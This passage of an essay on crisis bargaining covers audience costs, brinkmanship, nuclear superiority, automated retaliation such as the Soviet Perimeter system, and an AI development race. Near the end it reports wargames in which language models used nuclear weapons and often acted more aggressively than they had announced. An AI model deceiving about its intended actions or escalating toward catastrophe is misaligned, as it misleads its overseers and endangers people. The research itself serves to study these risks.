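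Snyder and Borghard doubt that the result holds in real politics, because a survey tells people about the broken threat and the news may not. In a similar experiment, Levendusky and Horowitz (2009) found that audience costs were much smaller when the president could point to new information that made backing down wise. The Reagan administration had this kind of excuse when it dropped a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union wasn't sending MiG fighters there.

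The comparison also mixes two complaints. A president who makes an empty threat has broken his word, but he has also threatened war, which some people dislike whether or not he follows through. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They concluded that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the reasons for punishing a leader vary considerably with the leader's constituency.

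Suppose that 60% of voters approve of a president who stays out of a crisis, 50% approve of one who threatens force and then uses it, and 40% approve of one who threatens force and backs down. Comparing the empty threat with staying out gives an audience cost of 20 points. But a president who carries out the threat also loses 10 points, so a president who has already made a threat has only a 10-point incentive to fight rather than back down.

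Now suppose that only 35% approve of the president who fights. Backing down is then the more popular choice, so the threat doesn't commit the president to fighting. The usual comparison would still show an audience cost of 20 points. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck 2011) makes this criticism of Tomz, who showed that audience costs exist but didn't compare them with the political cost of going to war. Trager and Vavreck ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

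Voters who punish a leader for backing down may mostly be judging the leader's competence. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) attributes more of the punishment to a belief that the leader is incompetent than to concern for the nation's honour, and criticises earlier surveys for not separating the two. If that is right, leaders can avoid much of the punishment by giving a good reason for backing down, which would fit what Levendusky and Horowitz found.

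### Whether the rival notices

A leader may face a real penalty at home that has no effect on the rival. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, found a similar gap in his signaling games, where sinking costs didn't sway opponents the way the players expected. The gap could well be wider for audience costs, because the rival has to predict how foreign voters would react if their leader backed down.

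Snyder and Borghard give psychological reasons why an authoritarian leader may never consider what a president would lose at home by backing down. People tend to see a foreign government as more united than it is, and to attribute its behaviour to its character instead of the pressures on it.

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. They found that both tying hands and sinking costs influenced how resolved a state seemed to legislators and the public. Legislators varied a lot in how credible they found these signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy and not on their military or political experience. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, similarly argue that people interpret costly signals based on what they already believe.

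The legislators were answering a survey, whereas Quek's players had real incentives when deciding whether to give way. People may recognise a signal when a researcher describes it and still not act on it. A government also can't choose who receives its signal, and the same public threat may persuade one minister in the rival capital but not another.

### Looking for audience costs in real crises

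Snyder and Borghard looked for the full audience-cost process in crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened autocracies, choosing cases that ought to suit the theory. They found hardly any sign of it. The Suez crisis of 1956 involved the clearest ultimatum, yet Britain backed down and, in their reading, the public didn't punish its leaders. In 1962 China stood firm against India's threats, and the two went to war. American voters did punish President Carter over the Iran hostage crisis. In the few cases where audience costs appeared, however, the public tended to favour a hard line already. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

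The Fashoda crisis of 1898, a confrontation between Britain and France on the upper Nile, shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his hard-line diplomatic correspondence, and observers thought he could no longer back down. But the public was furious with France before he published anything, and members of his cabinet were pressing him to stand firm. Retreating would probably have hurt Salisbury politically even if he had kept the correspondence secret.

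Trachtenberg (2012) studied a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence of audience costs. Earlier statistical studies had seemed to support the theory, because democracies appeared to win more of their crises. Downes and Sechser's *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) found that a large share of the cases in the underlying databases involved no relevant threat, and that democracies did no better than other states in data on actual coercive threats. Even if democracies did have an advantage, it might come not from audience costs but from choosing their targets more carefully, or from an opposition party whose support showed the rival that the country was united.

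Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who fear punishment make only threats that are likely to succeed, so historians will rarely find a leader being punished. Snyder and Borghard accept that this happens, but point out that some leaders still fail to carry out their threats, and that historians can examine what happened to them.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimate each country's audience costs from a model of repeated crises instead of using democracy as a stand-in. They find that higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because it expects to stand firm and make its opponent back down. Fearon's argument implies the same thing, but their model already assumes much of that argument, so the finding is weaker support than an independent test would be.

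Snyder and Borghard's ideal historical proof of audience costs would be a public that opposed using force and then punished its leader for backing down from a threat to use it. Few leaders would threaten force against their voters' wishes, so such cases would be rare even if voters hated broken promises. The historical evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that audience costs decide crises than against the claim that they exist.

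### Audiences in autocracies

Weeks (2008) argued that autocrats can also face audience costs if members of the ruling elite are able and willing to act together against them, and if foreign governments can see that this might happen. Statistical evidence from military disputes suggests that democracies are no better than most autocracies at creating audience costs.

Street protests can make a similar danger visible. Weiss (2013) studied how China handled anti-American protests in two crises. The government let students demonstrate after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but it stifled protests after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Nationalist protests are risky for an authoritarian government to allow and hard to suppress once they have grown. American officials could therefore take permission as a sign of resolve, and suppression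 as a sign that Beijing wanted to settle.

Snyder and Borghard don't count this as an audience cost in Fearon's sense, because the protesters are angry about the policy, not about a broken threat. The difference may not matter to the rival, since a government that would be punished for conceding is less likely to concede, whatever the reason for the punishment. It matters much more to a leader who hopes to create a commitment by making a speech, because the speech adds little if the penalty comes from anger that already exists.

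### Treaties, deployments and cheap force

Alliances offer another test of tied hands. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, compared two ways for a nuclear power to protect an ally. It can sign a defence treaty, which puts its reputation at stake, or station nuclear weapons on the ally's territory, which incurs a sunk cost. They found that treaties helped deter attacks but that stationing weapons added nothing to the effect.

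The treaties may not work by tying hands, even though this result seems to support Fearon. Reiter thinks alliances matter because members can coordinate their forces in peacetime, which makes them stronger. States may also sign treaties mainly with countries they would defend anyway. Reiter finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty since 1945, but this is weak evidence that the treaties bound anyone, because a treaty that lets a state stay out of a war is hard to violate. The result for stationed weapons fits Reiter's view less well, since he regards sunk costs as a way to gain credibility without losing flexibility.

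Some military signals may demand too little of the sender to be convincing. Post argues in *Flying to Fail* that displays of air power are weak signals because they put less at risk than moving ground troops or ships. Chamberlain argues more broadly in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that American threats no longer show much resolve because the United States has made war less of a burden on itself by using volunteers, contractors, drones and borrowed money. She counts eleven American attempts to coerce a rival with threats during the Cold War, of which six succeeded, and eight since then, of which two succeeded.

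Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, disputes three of the Cold War successes. For example, Chamberlain credits a secret nuclear threat with making China accept American terms in Korea in 1953, but no evidence shows that the threat reached Chinese officials, and China conceded nothing it hadn't already agreed to. Counting the three cases as failures lowers the Cold War success rate to 27%. With only 19 cases, even the original difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.198).

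Sechser also finds the logic odd. If a state loses little by using force, its rivals have every reason to expect it to do so, and Zegart has argued that drones make American threats more credible for this reason. Sechser thinks the problem is instead that the United States would still lose a lot in a long ground war, and its rivals know it. When President Obama ruled out sending ground troops to Libya in 2011, he showed Qaddafi how much the United States was willing to suffer. A state that relies on unmanned weapons may likewise struggle to convince anyone that it would accept heavy losses, even if it can easily threaten a small strike.

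### Pledges that outsiders cannot check

Anyone could see whether Britain had left Suez, but a breach of a promise about secret or technical work may never come to light.

Suppose a government would gain 2 by breaking a pledge and lose 10 if it were exposed. The pledge then binds the government only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 20%. Exposure is nearly certain if the pledge is to keep troops behind a border, but much less likely if it is to keep humans in control of an AI weapon. If the chance of exposure were 2%, the loss would have to exceed 100 for the pledge to bind. The rival also has to estimate this chance, and knows less about it than the government does.

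Leaders may face little penalty even if they are caught breaking a pledge. People who agree on the facts can still argue over what terms such as "human control" and "adequate safeguards" mean. A government could also justify its change of course by citing new, secret intelligence about a rival's progress, which voters could not check. Many pledges about AI are promises to hold back, and *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015) reports that leaders lose less support for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict than for making an empty threat.

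Threats against secret programmes have a similar weakness. If a president vows to act once a rival's AI project reaches a certain level of capability, the public has to rely largely on the president to learn whether it has. A president who wants to avoid a fight can say the project is still below that level. A rival that understands this will discount the threat, however firmly the president made it.

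A small audience with access to secret information may constrain a government more than a large public without it. Legislators with security clearances, senior officers and a project's own engineers could all learn of a breach. But, under the conditions Weeks set for elites in autocracies, they must be able to act together against the leader, and the rival must be able to see that they could. Secrecy makes both harder. Insiders may risk prison by telling anyone what they know, and a foreign rival can't easily tell whether they are silent because their government is keeping its word or because they are afraid to speak.

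A government can partly avoid this problem by promising something visible. If it pledges to publish a model's test results by a fixed date, everyone will know if it misses the date. But the rival still has to judge whether the government reported the results honestly and tested its most capable model.

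## Brinkmanship: threats that leave something to chance

Nuclear powers have put pressure on one another in crises over Berlin, Cuba and Taiwan, even though it seems that none of them could credibly threaten another with nuclear war. A penalty for backing down makes a threat believable only if it outweighs what the leader would lose by fighting. A war between two nuclear powers could destroy both countries, which is far worse than any penalty a leader would face at home, and the target knows this.

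### Rocking the boat

The classic explanation comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. Suppose two people share a rowing boat, and one threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows. The other won't believe the threat. But if the first starts rocking the boat, it might tip over even though neither wants it to, which gives the other a reason to row.

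Brinkmanship works because the state practicing it doesn't fully control what happens. If a state says only that it may go to war, it still has to decide, and its rival can guess that it will decide against war. But a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misunderstanding between governments could start a war that neither side would have chosen, so the rival can't dismiss the danger on the grounds that war would be irrational.

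Schelling pictures the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, instead of the edge of a cliff. Nobody can tell exactly how likely a climber is to slip. A climber who takes a few steps down endangers anyone roped to him, even if he tries to keep his footing. The perfect tool for brinkmanship would be a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner could not switch it off until the rival complied. Real states have cruder methods, such as sending an armoured column towards Berlin.

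This changes what a small military force can achieve. Schelling compares American troops in Europe to a series of tripwires, each with some chance of setting off a general war. The troops could have raised that risk even if Reiter is right that presidents didn't send them as a tripwire. Schelling also argues that a threat to fight a limited war can deter a rival that expects to win it, because the war might grow.

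A state can often just wait if it wants to stop a rival from acting. To make a rival reverse something, it usually has to create a danger and share it until the rival complies. Schelling gives the example of a driver who speeds up to frighten an armed hitchhiker into throwing away his gun. The driver is also in danger until the hitchhiker gives in, so the risk must be small enough to bear for that long. A 1% risk of disaster each week adds up to 9.6% over ten weeks.

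### How much risk a state will accept

Suppose winning a dispute is worth 10 to a state, yielding is worth 0 and disaster is worth −90. If the state could be sure of winning by running a risk r of disaster, it would expect 10 × (1 − r) − 90 × r, which equals 10 − 100r. This is better than yielding as long as r is below 10%. In general, the highest risk a state will accept is:

(value of winning − value of yielding) ÷ (value of winning − value of disaster)

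| Winning | Yielding | Disaster | Highest accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −90 | 10% |
| 20 | 0 | −90 | 18% |
| 10 | −10 | −90 | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | −40 | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | −990 | 1% |

Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) derives the same formula and defines resolve as the highest risk a state will accept. This definition explains why one state can have an advantage even when each can destroy the other, because the state that cares more about the dispute can credibly run more risk.

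Schelling's calculations also show why a state might prefer to threaten a risk of disaster even if it could commit itself to certain disaster. Suppose both sides have the values in the first row, and there is a 20% chance that the rival will defy any threat, perhaps because it did not understand the threat. A threat of certain disaster is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 to the state that makes it. A threat with just over a 10% risk of disaster also persuades a rival that can be persuaded, but it is worth about 6.2 because defiance leads to disaster only about a tenth of the time.

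### A contest in risk

Powell analysed these contests in *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, a chapter of his 1990 book. In the simple version he published in 2003, the danger grows as long as the crisis lasts, and each state decides when it would quit. He compares this to an auction in which the states bid risk instead of money. The state willing to hold on longer wins, but both run the risk that builds up before the other quits.

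If both sides know which of them is more resolved, there is no crisis. The less resolved side gives way at once, because it can't win and would only endanger itself by raising the risk. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolved. As the danger grows, a state that holds on shows that it isn't one of the less resolved types, which would already have quit. The risk of disaster is greatest when the balance of resolve is unclear, and falls as it becomes obvious which side would outlast the other.

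States usually quit long before they reach the highest risk they would accept. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks the other's limit is equally likely to be above or below 10%. A state whose own limit is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%. It would accept a 10% risk for certain victory, but holding on a little longer only makes victory somewhat more likely.

A state's decision to quit therefore depends on its beliefs about its rival as well as its own resolve, so the more resolved side can lose. Suppose winning is worth 20 to A and 10 to B, so that A would accept an 18% risk of disaster and B only 10%. Holding on for another week adds a 5% risk of disaster, and a side that holds on will quit at the end of the week if its rival hasn't. A should hold on only if it thinks B is at least 24% likely to quit, while B should hold on only if it thinks A is at least 47% likely to quit.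 If A thinks B is 20% likely to quit, and B thinks A is 50% likely to quit, A quits and B holds on.

A state can win by seeming tougher than it is. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling quotes a character from a Joseph Conrad novel who carries the means to make himself deadly. The character says he is protected by other people's belief that he would use those means.

### More force brings more risk

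In these models, armies matter only as a way to create danger. Powell added a trade-off in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015). A state may also be able to take what it wants by force, but using more force can make nuclear war more likely.

Suppose a small operation has a 30% chance of success and carries a 1% risk of nuclear war, while a large one has a 60% chance of success and carries a 5% risk. With the values in the first row of the table, the small operation is worth about 2.1 to the attacker and the large one is worth 1.2, so the attacker does better by holding back most of its army. If the large operation carried only a 3% risk, it would be worth about 3.1 and the attacker would choose it.

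Powell finds that a challenger uses less military power when the balance of resolve is more likely to favour the defender. He also finds that a sharper trade-off between power and risk makes very violent conflicts less likely and smaller ones more likely, a version of the stability-instability paradox. Efforts to make escalation less likely could therefore prevent some small conflicts while making large ones more attractive.

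A state can try to escape the trade-off by finding a military option that works without provoking nuclear war. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a threat of limited conventional success can coerce a nuclear-armed rival if, among other conditions, the operation can succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds the challenger wants to respect. The challenger then relies on controlling escalation rather than on a shared risk of losing control. But it must judge those thresholds correctly, and the rival has good reason to keep them vague.

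### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), describe how the blockade pressured the Soviet Union by creating a chance that someone would start shooting.

Kennedy chose to run that risk. According to Marc Trachtenberg, whose conclusions Powell quotes, leading officials believed that nuclear war could come without either side deliberately starting one. They accepted some of that risk and consciously manipulated it to influence what the Soviet Union could do. Trachtenberg thought brinkmanship implied that leaders were eager to run risks, and he didn't find such eagerness. Powell replies that, in the theory, leaders hate raising the risk and do it only because they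 hate backing down even more.

Other dangers were unplanned. A confused American U-2 pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and American warning systems produced several false reports of missiles. These events made the crisis seem to be slipping out of control, as Schelling's theory requires, but they didn't signal anyone's resolve. Kennedy would have been wrong to take the shootdown as a message from Khrushchev. The incidents also frightened both sides, so it's hard to say whom they helped.

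Pauly and McDermott point out that no accident launched a missile by itself, and leaders still had to decide how to respond to each one. Powell had argued in an earlier article that if leaders keep control and would never rationally start a nuclear war, nothing is left to chance. Pauly and McDermott answer that leaders can be angry, humiliated or frightened, and may misunderstand what a rival intended, so a threat can be credible because nobody knows how a particular person will react under that strain. If they are right, the danger in a crisis depends heavily on who is in charge, and a calm leader can reduce it even after an accident.

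Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, and Pauly and McDermott conclude that he was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the risk. The outcome alone doesn't prove this, because a more resolved side can quit first if it misjudges its rival. Kennedy also made concessions, promising not to invade Cuba and privately agreeing to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The danger may have pushed both leaders towards a bargain.

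Nobody knows how likely inadvertent war was in past crises. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, a discussion among security scholars, notes that brinkmanship rests on the assumption that inadvertent war is a strong possibility. Schelling offered no systematic evidence for this assumption, though later research on accidents and military command has supplied some. He warned that surviving a crisis doesn't prove it was safe, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe. Survival doesn't prove that the crisis was very dangerous either, and a string of near misses without nuclear war is compatible with quite different estimates of the risk.

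### Do bigger arsenals win crises?

A state that would suffer less in a nuclear war should be willing to run a greater risk of one. In the table, reducing the disaster loss from 90 to 40 doubles the accepted risk. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig used this reasoning to argue that larger arsenals give states an advantage. He studied 52 pairings of a state with an opponent, drawn from 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win.

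In the same journal issue, however, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. It examined more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that demanded a change in another state's behaviour. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book, explains that coercion works best when a state can either take what it wants or make resistance too painful. Nuclear weapons are of little use for conquest, and using them to punish a rival would have severe consequences for the state that did so.

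Both findings could be true because the two studies measured different things. Kroenig compared nuclear states with larger and smaller arsenals, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states that had nuclear weapons with states that didn't. Kroenig also counted successfully resisting a demand as a win. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at attempts to make a rival do something, which is usually harder. More nuclear weapons might help a state stand firm against another nuclear power without helping it extract concessions.

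Neither dataset can settle the matter. Kroenig's 52 observations include each pair of states twice, once from each side, and come from only 20 crises, so they contain much less independent evidence than 52 separate cases would. Sechser and Fuhrmann have more cases, but states choose when to make threats. If nuclear powers get easy concessions without threatening anyone, their recorded threats will tend to involve the hardest demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this and still found no advantage, but such corrections depend on assumptions about threats that were never made. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that brinkmanship describes only one of four types of nuclear crisis. If so, studies that combine the types are likely to disagree.

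The formula is a reason to doubt that a numerical lead matters much when both sides could still destroy each other's cities. If a larger arsenal reduced the loss from disaster from 90 to 85, the accepted risk would rise only from 10% to 10.5%. A real reduction in vulnerability would matter more, but it could also make crises more dangerous. Powell finds that an American missile defence would make a small nuclear state more likely to back down. Unless the defence was extremely effective, it would probably also raise the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting the United States, because American leaders would press harder in a crisis.

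### When the shared danger is loss of control over AI

Powell gives two conditions for brinkmanship. Both sides must regard some outcome as worse than giving in, and their efforts to win must make that outcome more likely. A race to build advanced AI could meet both conditions. Rendall and colleagues warn that besides the familiar dangers of being overtaken and of war, such a race could leave humanity unable to control the systems it produces. A state that cuts back on safety testing to move faster would raise that risk for its rival as well as itself.

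Under this formula, a government could knowingly accept a very large risk. Suppose it values winning the race at 10, losing control of AI at −90, and coming second at −60 because it thinks that would mean permanent domination by its rival. It would then accept a risk of losing control of up to 70 ÷ 100, or 70%, if taking that risk guaranteed victory over its rival. Exaggerated talk about what the winner will gain is therefore dangerous in itself, because it can raise the risk a government will accept.

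But racing can create this danger without anyone meaning it as a threat, since each side may hurry simply to get ahead. Schelling recognised that a shared risk can be a by-product of things states do for other reasons. However, the risk can coerce a rival only if the rival notices it and knows how to end it. In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev knew what Kennedy wanted. In an AI race there may be no demand to meet, and if one state stops, its rival may carry on and endanger both of them anyway. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of the catastrophe does not affect either side's decision in such a race, and so deters neither.

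A government can't be frightened by a danger it doesn't believe in. Suppose governments A and B would each accept up to a 10% risk of losing control in return for winning. A thinks another year of hasty development carries a 12% risk, and B thinks it carries 1%. A will stop and B will carry on, although they are equally resolved and face the same real danger. B wins because it is more sceptical of the danger, and if B is wrong, its victory may be a disaster. If A tried to use its own haste as a threat, B would see only a competitor speeding up and would have a reason to go faster.

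This also gives governments a reason to understate the danger. In 1962 neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could plausibly claim to think that nuclear war was harmless. But experts still disagree about whether advanced AI would escape human control, so a government can play down that risk whatever it believes in private. An accident might change a sceptic's mind, as a false warning can in a nuclear crisis, but the developer may hide it, and a rival that hears of it may blame the developer's carelessness rather than the technology.

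The danger in an AI race may also continue after the contest ends. In the Cuban missile crisis, both sides could reduce the risk of war once the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles. But a state that wins an AI race by cutting corners still has a hastily built system, and the risk may be greatest when the state starts using it.

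## Handing the threat to a machine

In the crises over Berlin and Cuba, a person had to decide whether to launch. Leaders who have staked their reputation on a threat can accept the damage to it and back down, and an officer who sees a false alarm can ignore it. A state could remove that human decision by building a machine that retaliates automatically.

Suppose state A loses 10 if a rival seizes a territory and A lets the rival keep it, and 90 if A responds with nuclear weapons, because the rival would retaliate in kind. Once the territory is gone, A does better to accept the loss. The rival can work this out, so it ignores A's threats. Now suppose A has connected its missiles to sensors and a computer that will launch them if the rival's army crosses the border. A would still rather accept the loss, but it no longer has the choice. The rival must either stay out or start a nuclear war,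 so it stays out.

In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn took this reasoning to its extreme by imagining a "doomsday machine", a computer-controlled device that would destroy all human life if the Soviet Union attacked the United States in some specified way. Kahn thought it would be a terrifying deterrent, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone.

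### Three conditions for an automatic threat

A doomsday machine deters a rival only if the rival knows about it, believes that nobody can switch it off, and can avoid triggering it. The nearest real equivalent is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked. Once someone activated it, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the Soviet leadership, it passed launch authority to a protected bunker. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers there were to fire small command rockets, which would fly across the country and launch the remaining missiles.

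The Soviet Union said little about Perimeter, although a secret machine can't deter anyone. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how future AI systems might make binding commitments, calls this secrecy inexplicable. But the system may have been meant to reassure Soviet leaders. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they are killed have less reason to launch at the first doubtful warning, whether or not the enemy knows about the system.

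Announcing that a machine will carry out a threat isn't enough to make the threat credible, because a state without such a machine could make the same announcement. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could demonstrate or test its system. Proving that the system is switched on might require the rival's cooperation, and *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that the target of a threat has little reason to help verify it. By contrast, a state that is offered a promise wants to verify it.

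The officers in Perimeter's bunker could also have refused to launch. This may not have weakened the threat much, because they would have been deciding after a nuclear attack had apparently killed their leaders. The ability to refuse would do far more to weaken a threat to start a nuclear war over a border. Any government that automated such a threat would want a hidden override, and its rival would suspect that it had one. Reiter calls giving the decision to a computer perhaps the most extreme way of tying hands. He argues that leaders avoid binding themselves completely, and the Soviet choice to keep officers in the system fits that view.

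When nobody can stop a machine, its owner also has difficulty rewarding a rival for giving in. Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that autonomy can make threats more credible but may make reassurance impossible if nobody can easily reverse the machine's decisions. This is less of a problem if the rival only has to stay behind a border. If the rival has to withdraw, the owner must be unable to switch the machine off before the withdrawal and certain to switch it off afterwards.

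Finally, the rival must be able to keep the machine from firing. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and didn't report it up the chain of command, but an automatic system would have had no officer to make that judgment.

Mistakes make the threat weaker as well as more dangerous. If a rival thinks the machine has a 20% chance of firing no matter what the rival does, that risk gives the rival no reason to give in, and may give it a reason to try to disable the machine.

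### Testing an automated threat on the public and MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin was threatening to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, he announced that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected such an attack, and British and American intelligence confirmed that the system was on.

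| | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant effect |
| Effect on support for attacking | Down | No significant effect | Down about 9 points |
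| Effect on the perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant effect |

In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed attacking when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it wasn't. But 42% to 47% supported an attack in each version. The second survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. This made the two versions more alike, and the effect on support for attacking was no longer significant.

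The politicians' answers are harder to explain. They each read both versions, in random order, and put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both. Yet they were less willing to attack when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for a new technology and didn't want to risk relying on it. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive them for backing down from a machine, which would fit the earlier finding that leaders lose less support when they have a good excuse.

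The results on accidents complicate the case for automation. People in the first survey thought automation made a launch more likely if NATO attacked, but also made a mistaken launch more likely, by almost the same amount, if NATO didn't. If the two answers are comparable, automation made the situation look more dangerous without making compliance look any safer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could persuade a target to back down, but that would make sense only if backing down led Russia to switch the system off.

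The experiments also leave out much of the problem, because participants read that the system existed and was running, whereas a real government would have to determine that for itself. The surveys therefore show only how people might respond to an automated threat they believed, and even that evidence is mixed.

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider has run crisis games in which players fear losing contact with their nuclear forces. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that players in many of these games wanted to automate their launch systems completely. Like Perimeter's designers, they wanted to make sure they could retaliate, not to win a dispute by frightening the other side.

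### Weapons that put no lives at risk

Drones raise the opposite worry, that a threat is hard to believe when the state making it has little to lose. Chamberlain used this reasoning to explain why American threats had become less effective. Amy Zegart argued in 2020 that low costs can make a threat more credible, because a state can keep up a drone campaign for a long time without losing pilots or public support.

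Both arguments can be right. In the running example, the unresolved type of state values fighting at −1, because an even chance of winning a territory worth 4 doesn't make up for losses of 3. If drones cut those losses to 1, fighting is worth 1, and the state will fight instead of backing down. Its threat is now credible, as Zegart argues. But a resolved state would make the same threat, so the rival can't tell which type it faces. If the rival can escalate and push the losses back up to 3, the unresolved state will quit.

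Erik Lin-Greenberg found in wargames that players escalated less after a rival shot down a drone than after it shot down a crewed aircraft. States may therefore find it easier to send drones into a dispute, and easier to stop once fighting starts. For the same reason, drones make poor tripwires. A government can ignore the loss of a drone in a way that it couldn't ignore the deaths of soldiers, unless it has programmed its other weapons to fire back without human approval.

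### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An automated threat could also depend on software that assesses a situation instead of following a fixed rule. To see how such software might behave, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games. Each pair played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

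Every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose its actual one. Its options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the side that chose the more aggressive action usually gained territory. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming more extreme by accident, and only the side that took it would know it was an accident.

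At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear attacks were rarer. Gemini chose one deliberately, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's less extreme choices into all-out attacks. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back off, with opponents de-escalating after 25% of nuclear-level actions and 18% of those that involved tactical use or worse. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

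The models' announcements matched their actions about 70% of the time on average. Claude's matched 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at high levels Claude exceeded its announcements 60% of the time. This illustrates a weakness of reputation that *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes. If the stakes rise over time, a player can profit from being honest while they are low, whatever it does later.

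GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It lost all its open-ended games against the other models, usually after showing restraint, but won 75% of its games with a time limit. In one of the timed games, GPT-5.2 had often held back, and on the 19th turn Gemini predicted that it would do so again. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which the accident rule turned into an all-out attack.

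Payne's rules probably explain some of this aggression. A player that conceded usually lost ground automatically, and escalating was often the way to win. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. The game made deception easy by requiring an announcement separate from the action. The models did deceive and escalate, but the figures don't show how often they would do so under other rules.

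*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and had them choose from a list of options in each. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, though nuclear threats were much more common. By contrast, GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games for Payne. A game contains many decisions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the test format clearly matters a great deal.

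Small changes to a question can alter a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language of the question and, according to Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

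These games can't show what human leaders would do. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same tasks for comparison, and a model has no country to lose. Payne finds support for Schelling's ideas in the models' reasoning, but the models learned from text that includes writing on Cold War strategy, so they may be repeating those ideas. The games are more useful as warnings about the models. A government that relied on a model to carry out a threat could not be sure what it had committed itself to.

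### Commitment by inspectable code

A government can use simpler software to make commitments that anyone can check. Suppose two governments must each decide whether to race or hold back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race.

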